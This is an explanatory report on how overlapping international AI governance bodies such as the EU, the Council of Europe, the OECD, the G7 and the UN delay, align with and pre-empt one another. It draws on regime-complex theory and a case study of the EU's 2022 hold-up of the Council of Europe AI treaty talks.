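# How overlapping AI governance regimes delay, align with and pre-empt one another

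## The institutions, their instruments and the stages at which timing matters

Several international bodies write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at the same time, and the timing of one body's actions can change what another can do. In 2022 the European Commission got the Council of Europe to postpone negotiations on an AI treaty because the European Union (EU) was still drafting its own AI law and wanted the treaty to agree with it. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, five weeks after the EU law entered into force.

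No higher authority decides which of these bodies should act first, and the same governments belong to many of them. France is a member of the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations, and it helped found a network of government institutes that test AI models. French officials may face the same question in all six, each with its own schedule.

### The bodies and what each can issue

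The EU is the only body here that can make law for companies directly. An EU regulation binds everyone within its scope in all 27 member states, with no further vote in national parliaments. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is one such regulation. It carries fines and also applies to companies outside the EU that put AI systems or models on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, amend and adopt them.

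The Council of Europe is an organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU and older than it, and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Newcomers often mistake it for part of the EU, which has two bodies with similar names, the European Council and the Council of the EU. The Council of Europe's *Securing the Digital Future* page lists 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. The organisation cannot legislate. Its member governments negotiate treaties, which bind only those who ratify them. The EU is not a member, but it can join these treaties as a party in its own right, alongside states. In 2026, for example, it signed a treaty on confiscating criminal assets together with eight countries (Council of Europe, 2026). The 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is called the Framework Convention,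 and states outside Europe may also join it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brings together mostly wealthy market economies. It usually issues recommendations, which have no legal force, though members review one another's progress on them. The G7 is an even looser group of seven large democracies, in which the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty, and its presidency changes every year. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it issued the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can report publicly on how they follow the code through an OECD scheme.

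The United Nations has 193 member states. Its General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, as is the ethics text of UNESCO, a UN agency. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can make rules.

Governments also hold summits alongside these standing bodies. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. According to GIGA, a German institute for area studies, attendance grew from 100 people from 30 countries at the British summit to over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries in Paris. The agenda also widened, from the safety of the most capable models to growth, inclusion and access.

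Nine countries and the EU launched the safety-institute network, since renamed, in November 2024. Its members are government bodies that test advanced AI models and compare their methods. The network itself cannot order a company to do anything. Standards organisations cannot either, but others wait for their work. The European ones, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical details of how companies can comply with the AI Act.

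The newest of these institutions is China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, found that a year later it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no settled rules on funding or decision-making. They scored fifteen AI institutions and instruments from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, independent funding, a voting procedure and a clear membership list. The AI Act got 5, the Framework Convention and the OECD principles 4, the G7 process, the safety-institute network and the new UN bodies 3, and the Chinese proposal 1. These scores support a rough ordering at most, because the scale applies the same criteria to laws and organisations and nobody has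 yet checked whether a second coder would give the same scores. Their finding about membership is more reliable. Most Western-led bodies admit members by shared values, capability or region, while the UN bodies admit any state and the Chinese organisation is meant to. Governments excluded from a body have no vote on its timetable, which is one reason to want a forum of their own.

### From mandate to enforcement

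Work on a treaty begins with a mandate, the decision that authorises officials to negotiate. They draft a text, and the organisation adopts a final version, which does not yet bind anyone. A government signs to show that it intends to join, and later commits itself in law by ratifying, usually after a vote in parliament. Once enough parties have ratified, the treaty enters into force, which means it becomes law for those who have joined. A duty may have its own later application date, from which people must obey it. Enforcement starts when an authority has the power and the staff to act on a breach.

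The Framework Convention has passed most of these stages but has not entered into force. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and counted 21 signatories, 20 states and the EU, when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page still listed no other ratification. The treaty enters into force a little over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five come from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

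An EU regulation has no signature or ratification stage as a treaty does. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages over the following years. Bans on certain uses applied first, from February 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task (large language models, for example), followed in August 2025, but the Commission could fine those makers only from August 2026. For a voluntary code, adoption is the last formal step, and companies then decide whether to follow it.

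Another body's work can interfere at almost any of these points. Before talks begin, a government or bloc that is also working on rules elsewhere can delay its negotiators' mandate, as the EU did in 2022. During drafting, negotiators can copy definitions from a text that another organisation has already finished and keep within the limits it sets. Most of these bodies adopt texts by consensus, and a government that prefers a rival text has a reason to withhold its agreement.

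Overlap between regimes affects even signature, which demands little of a state. None of the EU's 27 member states is on the list of signatories. The EU claims exclusive external competence over the treaty, meaning sole power to conclude an agreement that may affect its common rules, and that bars its members from joining individually without its authorisation. This also affects ratification and entry into force, because 27 of the 46 Council of Europe members cannot decide on their own to ratify.

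Later stages depend on work done by others. A duty may have a date in law and still be hard to obey if the technical standards are missing. For that reason, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses through a second regulation, the AI Omnibus of 2026. Enforcement can also depend on another instrument. When the EU ratified the Framework Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies in the European Union by implementing the AI Act. If it does so, a change in the AI Act's calendar also changes when some of the treaty's commitments apply to those companies, without any amendment to the treaty.

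### The instruments, 2019 to 2026

The table lists the main instruments by date. An instrument here is any text that an institution issues to guide conduct, whether or not it has legal force.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Reaches private developers? | Addresses severe harm from advanced models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | May 2019 | Voluntary | Yes, as guidance | Only through a general principle of safety |
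| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Voluntary | Indirectly, through governments | No |
| Hiroshima code (G7) | October 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political statement | Appeals to them only | Yes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Voluntary company pledges | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act (EU) | In force August 2024 | Binding | Yes | Yes, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
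| Framework Convention (Council of Europe) | Open for signature September 2024 | Binding on parties once in force; one ratification by late October 2026 | Each party chooses how | No |
| Safety-institute network, founding statement | November 2024 | None | Only where companies cooperate | Yes, through testing |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Political statement | No | Barely |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes | Yes |
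| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Political statement | No | In general terms |
| UN resolution on the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Sets up bodies; no duties on AI | No | As a subject of study |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Voluntary | No | No |
| AI Omnibus (EU) | 2026 | Binding | Yes | No; its main effect is to postpone duties on high-risk uses |

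Eleven of these fourteen place no legal duty on anyone who builds or uses AI. Of the remaining three, one is not yet in force and another amends the AI Act. So if a binding safety rule means a legal duty on developers or deployers to assess or reduce serious harm, with a penalty or remedy for breach, only the AI Act among these instruments imposes one on the makers of the most capable models. (Its "high-risk" category is a different thing. That covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, where the harm usually falls on one person at a time.)

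The Framework Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is a human-rights treaty and does not single out frontier models, the most capable ones. Article 1 sets its aim as keeping activities across the life of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties can choose how to cover companies and other private actors, either by applying the treaty's own principles and obligations to them or by taking other suitable measures. Norway declared in 2024 that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations, and Ukraine declared in 2025 that it would take other measures.

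Voluntary texts can still influence binding ones. Floridi (2026), in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, distinguishes soft law that prepares for a binding instrument from soft law that substitutes for one. Signs of the preparatory kind include a review clause, a stated path and timetable to a binding text, named actors with specific responsibilities, and a duty to report. By these signs, he classes the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts, along with UNESCO's, as mostly substitutes. Of these prominent texts, he thinks only the OECD principles are arguably an exception. But he assesses each text on its own. A declaration with none of the four features may still supply wording or working habits that a legislature later adopts, and its readers could not know this in advance.

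### A regime complex

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) introduced the term, defining it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". The paper studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which for most of history were free for anyone to take. Over the twentieth century governments turned them into property through at least five institutions: a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food and agriculture body, a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the World Trade Organization's intellectual-property agreement, and the UN biodiversity convention. Each had its own members and purpose. A decision in one did not carry over to the others, and no rule determined which should prevail when they conflicted.

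Raustiala and Victor's account already includes timing. They observe that no single negotiation settles everything at once and that there are "multiple negotiations on different timetables", with different actors dominating each. They expected two consequences that bear directly on AI. First, existing rules constrain the content of new ones, so negotiators seldom start from scratch. Second, because nobody can keep detailed rules consistent across every forum, diplomats either write savings clauses, which mark where one agreement stops and another begins, or settle on broad wording and leave the hard parts to whoever implements it. Broad wording gets a text adopted sooner but moves the dispute to the application stage.

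A Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis remarked that few people had yet described AI governance in these terms. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) was an early exception. It contrasted AI with trade, where the World Trade Organization sits at the centre, and used a Council of Europe inventory to show how fast the field was growing. From 2015 to 2021, international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives and national authorities launched 154, with the international organisations overtaking in 2020. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) called the result a weak regime complex and proposed strengthening coordination among the existing bodies. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft report that sorts policy instruments by how abstract they are and counts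 eight layers in 2020 and fifteen in 2025.

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic attempt to measure the whole AI regime complex in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Guey and colleagues, they coded more than a hundred institutions and found a field that is non-hierarchical, concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function. Geith's earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, uses a new dataset to follow international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. It describes the complex along four dimensions: scale (roughly, how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how much they overlap) and hierarchy (whether any outranks the rest).

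Each of the three findings affects timing. Without a hierarchy, nobody can set the order in which the institutions work. Because functions are only weakly divided, two organisations are likely to write about the same thing in the same year, rather than one writing principles while the other writes tests. The concentration in Europe means that the relation between the EU and the Council of Europe matters outside Europe too, because a disagreement between them can hold up a treaty that Canada and Japan have also signed. The coding probably understates the Chinese-led part of the field because, as Guey and colleagues point out, it ended before the newest bodies appeared. A count of institutions also gives a minor advisory group the same weight as a regulator that can fine a company.

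### When timing becomes a conflict

Overlapping regimes do not necessarily conflict. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that scholars too often assume complexity is either good or bad for global governance, when its effects depend on why actors turn an overlap into an open conflict over whose norms should prevail. Differences in timing do not necessarily cause conflict either, since two bodies may publish on the same subject a year apart without interfering with each other. At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues report, one speaker wanted to distinguish real divergence from apparent divergence, which arises when governments move in the same direction at different speeds.

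A sequencing conflict occurs when the timing of one body's instrument hinders, reshapes or displaces another's. This can happen without anyone planning it, as when one organisation displaces another's text by finishing first. Pre-emption is a narrower term for acting first, or claiming sole authority, so that another body's rule is blocked, narrowed or made redundant.

Intent to delay needs separate proof, because translation, elections, legal review and crowded parliamentary timetables take up months even when nobody is trying to slow an international organisation down. The evidence should show that a person or body with power over the calendar requested or ordered the delay, and that the recorded reason refers to the other instrument. The 2022 postponement meets this standard, but a national parliament's silence does not, even if someone benefits from it.

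The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention needed five ratifications, including three from member states, to enter into force, as the Framework Convention does. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, 31 months later. By December 2026, the Framework Convention had been open for signature for 27 months. Its slow progress so far is about what a Council of Europe treaty on a new technology might show without any obstruction, so the length of the wait alone is not evidence that the EU's control over its members' ratifications has caused a delay.

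## Why a body moves first or waits

Political scientists have studied overlapping institutions mainly to find out whether overlap helps or harms cooperation. Pratt (2023), in *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes*, describes one camp that thinks having several institutions makes rules more flexible and legitimate, and another that thinks governments use the choice to escape strict rules. Neither camp focuses on how soon a binding rule arrives, so any conclusions about speed drawn from their theories are partly inference. But the theories do explain why a government would hurry one institution along and hold another back.

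### Choosing and changing the forum

Forum shopping is easiest to see in trade disputes. A country that belongs to both the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a regional trade agreement can often bring the same complaint under either. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argued that the complainant considers where the precedent will be useful later as well as the ruling it expects. A WTO ruling sets a precedent for trade with nearly every country, while a regional ruling does so for only a few partners. A country that expects to bring more such cases may therefore want the wider precedent. A country that fears others will use the same argument against it may file regionally, or not at all.

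Choosing one forum can leave a related claim in another undecided. During a long dispute with the United States over sugar, Mexico taxed American soft drinks. Mexico wanted the whole dispute settled under the North American trade agreement, where it had already requested a panel. The United States challenged only the tax at the WTO and won, while Mexico's own claim remained undecided.

Forum shopping among bodies that write rules, rather than judge disputes, can speed up rule-making or slow it down. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses landmines as an example of faster rule-making. Campaigners and some governments lost patience with the UN talks on conventional weapons and moved to a separate process, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But a government that wants no rule can move an issue to a forum with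 no power and tell voters that it has acted. Success depends heavily on power, and the United States has led most of the successful moves. It also vetoed a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD. Forum shopping should therefore speed up binding rules where a willing group can go ahead alone, and slow them down where the rule needs the support of a powerful state that doesn't want it.

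Regime shifting is a larger move, in which governments take the lawmaking itself to another institution and use the new rules to challenge the old ones. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer 2009) studies the strategy in patent and copyright law, and *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) describes its best-known case. In the early 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad. The UN's intellectual-property agency gave every country one vote, and developing countries there were asking for lower standards. So the richer countries took the subject to the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which opened in 1986. There they could offer access to their markets, and the United States could threaten sanctions. The resulting 1994 agreement, TRIPS, set minimum standards that WTO members can enforce against one another.

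That was a fast route to binding law for those who had something the others needed. The argument continued, as developing countries then took their case to bodies dealing with biodiversity, public health and human rights.

Courts can also shift a regime. After September 2001 the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of people whose assets every state had to freeze, and those listed had no real way to contest their listing. Denmark and others discussed an independent reviewer in 2005, but few people at the UN expected the idea to succeed. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the regulation that applied the freezes in Europe, because it denied those listed a defence. The Security Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009. In 2011, after a second European judgment, it strengthened the office so that its sanctions committee could overrule a recommendation to remove a name only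 if all members agreed. Morse and Keohane think the Council had failed to act earlier because it did not find the threat from the court credible enough. Here an outside court sped up a safeguard against a binding rule, so regime shifting does not always favour more regulation.

### Conflict on purpose

Raustiala and Victor use the term "strategic inconsistency" for deliberately writing a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another. Diplomats working with legal texts find open contradictions hard to ignore, so the conflict forces the subject onto the agenda. In 1983 developing countries used the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to declare all plant genetic resources a common heritage, including the improved varieties that seed companies wanted to own. Governments reinterpreted the declaration in 1989 and 1991. Reinterpretation no longer worked after the 1992 biodiversity convention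 and the 1994 TRIPS agreement, so they negotiated a new treaty, which took until the early 2000s.

In the meantime, people had to work under both sets of rules. The international gene banks, which store seed samples for plant breeders, first tried to ignore the biodiversity convention. Then they tried separating samples collected before 1992, which anyone could use, from later ones, which came with conditions. But a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains, and nobody could sensibly divide its value among them by date and origin. Strategic inconsistency should therefore get governments to negotiate sooner than they otherwise would, but a binding settlement may still be a decade away.

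Deadlines made a large difference in the same case. The biodiversity negotiators had to finish for the 1992 Rio conference, and the TRIPS negotiators could not delay a whole trade round over plant varieties. Both groups produced a binding text, but TRIPS did so by letting each country choose between patents and another effective system of protection, and by promising a review after four years, which then fell far behind schedule. The food and agriculture body had no such deadline. When its rules clashed with the biodiversity convention in the 1990s, it did little until the main interests had agreed on a solution, which it then wrote into a treaty. Raustiala and Victor's evidence covers only one subject over several decades, but it gives a reason to distrust the date of adoption as a measure of speed.

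Some coalitions go further and found a rival institution, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. In their account, a coalition challenges an institution from outside, by this route or by regime shifting, when it has tried and failed to change the institution from within and has an alternative institution to turn to or could create one. Those conditions should normally be enough to make the old institution adapt, but it fails to do so if its members do not believe the threat or if someone with a veto blocks the change.

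Donor governments, international organisations and private foundations created the vaccine alliance GAVI, which challenged the World Health Organization's authority in global health. In trade, developing countries led the negotiation of the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 because they wanted more freedom to regulate genetically modified organisms than they expected to have under the WTO. China's proposed AI organisation may turn out to be a similar case.

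Founding a rival body takes money and staff, as well as time that officials could have spent negotiating in the old one. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that the strategy can work because this commitment of resources shows that the coalition means what it says. Starting a rival reduces everyone's gains from cooperation in the short run, but the two sides may then reach an accommodation that was out of reach before. On this account, competitive creation delays binding rules at first and may hasten them later. The theory specifies when the later gain should appear, but a government deciding whether to join a rival would have to accept the losses first.

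### Making room for others

Governments can also settle an overlap peacefully. *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (Henning and Pratt, 2020) summarises a theory by Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude about why this happens. The same governments often belong to both of the overlapping institutions, so a conflict between the two harms those governments whichever side they favour. They therefore adjust what each institution does until the two divide the work between them, even if nobody planned the division. Gehring and Faude found this pattern in the trade in genetically modified crops, where the WTO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization came to handle different parts of the subject.

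Division of labour should slow binding rules while institutions are still settling who does what, and speed them up once each can write rules for its own part independently. It also depends on shared membership. France belongs to both the OECD and the Council of Europe and can press for a sensible division between them, but China belongs to neither. Morse and Keohane treat trade in modified crops as an example of competitive creation, while Gehring and Faude treat it as an example of peaceful division. The accounts are compatible if the challenge came first and the adjustment followed, in which case an assessment of overlap would depend partly on when it was made.

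Of these mechanisms, deference is the most clearly expected to produce binding rules faster, because an organisation that defers can skip the drafting. Pratt, in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, defines deference as one organisation's acceptance of another's exercise of authority. The Security Council, for example, accepted counterterrorism rules written by the Financial Action Task Force, a separate intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Pratt also argued that organisations with weaker members tend to defer to those with stronger ones. The speed therefore has a drawback, since some governments end up with rules they had little or no part in writing.

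A body that defers to an existing regime may end up making no rule. Cihon and colleagues describe a "chilling effect" in environmental law, where negotiators left trade measures out of their treaties for fear of conflict with the WTO. The WTO did not have to object, because the expectation of conflict was enough for its existing rules to pre-empt new ones. When a body expects this kind of conflict, the prediction is that it will adopt no binding rule.

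Henning and Pratt argue that which of these mechanisms dominates depends on two features of a regime complex, namely whether some institutions have authority over others and whether the institutions do different jobs. International financial regulation has both features. Separate bodies cover banking, securities and accounting, and the Financial Stability Board has a mandate to referee between them. Henning and Pratt see little forum shopping there, but they expect that kind of complex to stagnate when its members are unhappy, since governments have nowhere else to go. They expect a complex with neither feature to have the most rule conflict and forum shopping, the weakest compliance, and only occasional collaboration.

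AI comes close to this last type, if Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg correctly coded the field as having no hierarchy and only a weak division by function. Henning and Pratt's prediction is therefore gloomy for AI, but the evidence for it is thin. They compared five complexes, which they chose and classified themselves, and found that they generally fit the prediction. They also measured cooperation and compliance, not speed.

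Pratt (2019) found an exception in election monitoring and development finance. Overlap can increase policy change when the institution with the stricter rules also offers governments more. A government that wants the world to believe in its election has a reason to invite the more demanding observers, because their approval is worth more. Something similar could happen in AI if a strict regime's approval helped companies sell their products elsewhere, but the theory does not guarantee that it will.

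### A model of waiting

A small calculation can show how these pressures combine. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that one body has a binding rule ready while another is still writing on the same subject. The first body can issue its rule now and risk having to revise it, or hold it until the other has finished. It waits if

p × c > v + d × T

The left side is the expected loss from acting too soon, where p is the chance that the other body's text will conflict with the rule and c is the loss from revising the rule if it does. The right side is what the body gives up by waiting, where v is the gain from setting the template that others follow, d is the harm done in each month without a rule, and T is the number of months of waiting. All amounts are in the same arbitrary unit.

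With p = 0.6, c = 10, v = 2 and d = 0.5, the expected cost of revision is 6 however long the body waits. The last row of the table shows the result when the body counts only a fifth of the harm, because the rest falls on people outside its membership.

| Months of waiting | Share of harm counted | Expected cost of revision | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Wait |
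| 12 | All | 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 | Act now |
| 12 | One fifth | 6 | 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 | Wait |

The break-even point is T = (p × c − v) ÷ d, which is eight months with these figures. For the body that counts only a fifth of the harm, d falls to 0.1 and T rises to forty months. By its own calculation, such a body can therefore wait more than three years without being careless or obstructive, while people outside it bear most of the harm.

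The decision also depends on p, the chance of conflict, which nobody can observe. With all the harm counted, a six-month wait is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5, and a twelve-month wait only if p is above 0.8. Two officials who agree on everything else can disagree about whether to wait because one has a lower opinion of the other body's draft.

Delays often come in stages, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the body waits six months and the other body then announces that it needs six more. The harm of the first six months has already happened, so the comparison is again 6 against 5, and waiting is still the better choice. After a year the body has given up 8 to avoid an expected loss of 6. Each decision to wait was reasonable given the dates it had, but it would have acted at once if it had known the true date. If both bodies are waiting for each other, T has no end.

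Governments can reduce c by including a savings clause between the two texts, because a conflict then needs less rewriting, and can reduce T by securing a credible deadline at the other body. Some instruments are also harder to revise than others. To change a treaty already in force, its parties usually have to go through another round of acceptance at home, whereas the EU can amend a regulation by passing another one. Other things equal, treaty-makers therefore have more reason to wait for the EU than the reverse.

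The model treats the other body's text as fixed, but moving first may lead that body to copy the rule, which would reduce the risk of conflict. It also assumes that waiting removes this risk entirely, though the text may be vague when it comes. Monthly harm is held constant, a poor assumption when the technology is improving quickly. If d doubles to 1, the break-even point falls from eight months to four. However, a hasty rule may prevent only part of the harm, in which case d is too high. The model allows only two choices, while a real body could also publish a voluntary text in the meantime, or adopt a binding one with a late application date and a review clause.

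Its most serious omission is probably politics inside the body. An international organisation is a group of governments, and some of them may have companies that profit from each month without a rule. For those governments, part of d is a benefit, and they can say they are waiting for consistency when they want to protect those profits.

### One central body or many

If a single institution wrote all the rules, it would never have to wait for another one, and p would be zero. This is the timing argument for centralising AI governance. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018. In 2019, Cihon, Maas and Kemp and four other researchers asked a UN panel for specialised central agencies. The three were more cautious in their 2020 paper, where they looked for evidence on each side in the history of trade, environmental and other treaties,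 and treated centralisation as a matter of degree.

The best argument for one strong agency is that it would have more power. Common trade rules were much weaker before the WTO existed, and afterwards its norms influenced even environmental treaties. A central body also saves effort, because separate forums each need their own experts, and small countries and civil-society groups cannot afford to attend them all. Under a single agency, governments that dislike a strict rule have fewer other forums to turn to.

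But Cihon and colleagues point out that such institutions take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. The number of parties was one cause of delay among several. The Uruguay Round also had to settle intellectual property and many other issues, and part of Kyoto's delay came from a clause requiring ratification by countries with a set share of emissions. Still, anyone who proposes a new agency to reduce waiting has to count the years spent creating it as part of T in the model above.

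A central body can also be brittle, meaning that when it fails, it fails badly. Companies that want to influence it need to lobby in only one place. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s, and an AI agency with an outdated mandate might keep its authority long enough to block something better. Supporters can reply that sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and a modular design would reduce this danger, and Cihon and colleagues agree that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation itself.

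Governance bodies also face a trade-off between depth and breadth that is hard to escape. Strict treaties attract fewer members, so those that every country joins tend to impose light duties. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The problem is acute for AI because the countries that lead in the technology are among those most likely to resist strict rules. An agency without those countries as members could issue binding rules quickly, but the rules would not reach some of the most important developers.

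Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue for a network instead. The strongest case for this comes from the idea of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies work on the same problem. Small groups can begin early, try different approaches and copy whatever works, and no single veto can stop everyone. The objection is that a network has nobody to decide between conflicting approaches. Henning and Pratt observe that organisations can share information and sit on one another's boards without giving any of them the right to set rules for the rest. Cihon and colleagues add that computing power and AI expertise are highly concentrated, so a free market of institutions may leave most of the choice to the largest powers.

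Roberts and colleagues' proposal to strengthen the existing weak complex is politically realistic. States that compete over AI are unlikely to hand control of it to a new agency, but they already attend the OECD and the UN and could coordinate better there without a new treaty. But coordination among bodies of equal authority can leave a contradiction in place for decades. From 1987, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this through the Kigali Amendment, and no environmental body had the authority to settle the matter sooner.

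Those who favour gradual repair can cite *Ordering global governance complexes*, a historical study of civil aviation that examines how states reduce conflict by merging institutions, dissolving them or changing their mandates. Governments can then centralise authority later, when they know which parts of the system need it. The trade system developed this way, from a general agreement and many separate treaties into the WTO, but it took decades, during which forum shopping and inaction were common.

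Cihon and colleagues left open the choice between a central body and fragmented governance. They warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and proposed that researchers first monitor whether AI institutions contradict one another, take steps to complement one another, and fill gaps in coverage. This advice is sensible if delay does little harm. But their own account of Kyoto suggests that governments that watch for several years before deciding to build an agency may then need another decade to get binding rules from it.

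## How the EU held back the Council of Europe treaty talks

The Council of Europe's negotiators first met in April 2022, a year after the European Commission had proposed the AI Act and two years before the EU adopted it. A preparatory committee had already spent more than two years on the subject and had recommended a binding instrument. On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers, through which the 46 member governments take the organisation's decisions, told the negotiating committee to draw up a treaty "speedily" and deliver the draft by 15 November 2023. It also told the committee to take account of other legal frameworks still under development, of which the AI Act was the obvious example.

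That summer the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, circulated a "zero draft", a starting text that no government had yet accepted. According to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the draft covered public and private providers and users of AI and left out only systems for national defence. It also defined practices that parties might prohibit, such as some kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition.

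### The pause in autumn 2022

The whole committee first discussed this draft at its second plenary, from 21 to 23 September 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the EU's delegation strongly supported the treaty but raised the problem of negotiating it at the same time as the AI Act. It said that until EU governments had agreed on a negotiating mandate, the Commission and EU member states could ask questions but could not take an official position on the draft. This restricted 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, but the committee still went ahead with its first reading.

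On the last day of its September session, the committee moved the next plenary from 23 to 25 November to 11 to 13 January 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), which gives no reason. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) attributes the delay to the Commission, which had unexpectedly told the plenary that it needed more time to align the treaty with the AI Act. Global Partners Digital is a human-rights group that opposed the delay, but its account fits the official minutes.

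Some Council of Europe officials were unhappy. On 4 November, Jan Kleijssen, the director responsible for the work, reminded participants at a meeting of the committee's bureau (its small steering group) that member states had a legal duty to follow the ministers' decisions on the treaty's deadline and content (Council of Europe, *Abridged Report*, 2022). A government such as France's therefore had to help finish a draft by November 2023 but, in the Commission's view, also had to take no position until the EU had authorised a negotiator, and no rule gave either obligation priority.

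The Council of the EU granted the mandate on 21 November 2022, three months after the Commission requested it. When talks resumed in January, they began with the final provisions, as the bureau had decided. The bureau had scheduled the chapter on risk assessment for February, but in January the committee postponed that too, and the February session dealt with the final clauses, the preamble and the follow-up mechanism, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session.

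In a joint reply to the EU, published as AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, civil-society observers had objected to the EU's suggestion that the committee begin with less important provisions such as the preamble. But the final clauses mattered to the EU. They included the rules for counting the signatures needed for entry into force and a provision on how EU members would apply the treaty among themselves. Serious bargaining over the rest of the treaty began only in spring 2023.

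### The legal lever

The Commission had no vote in Strasbourg. Its influence came from Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude international agreements that may affect its common rules. Without this provision, a member state might promise Japan or Canada something that EU law forbids. To decide whether an agreement may affect the common rules, the EU's Court of Justice asks whether EU law already covers the same area to a large extent, and it has held that foreseeable future law counts too.

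The Commission relied on both parts of that test. It cited existing EU laws on product safety, data protection and discrimination, as well as the proposed AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU were still negotiating. The unfinished bill gave the Commission a reason to ask for more time and strengthened its claim to be the sole negotiator.

The Commission needs authorisation to negotiate even if it claims sole competence. Under Article 218 of the same treaty, it has to recommend that talks begin, and the Council of the EU then authorises them and can issue negotiating directives. This explains what happened in September, when the Commission held that member states could not speak for themselves, although it did not yet have permission to speak for them.

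Once the EU had its mandate, the duty of sincere cooperation applied to member states' conduct in the talks. This duty requires the EU and its members to help each other carry out tasks under the EU treaties. *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (Council of the European Union, 2022) applied it by asking member states that attended to support the EU's negotiator "in full mutual respect". They could still take part, but they were expected to defend a common position.

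The Commission and the EU's member governments disagreed about how far the mandate went. The governments authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called this limit legally incorrect and added that, judging by the zero draft, the whole treaty might fall within exclusive competence anyway. The dispute made little difference to the drafting, but it would matter once governments had to decide who could ratify the treaty.

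The Commission's position in September was also open to question. The mandate confirmed that national security remained each member state's sole responsibility, so the EU's exclusive competence alone does not explain why France or Germany had to keep quiet on that subject.

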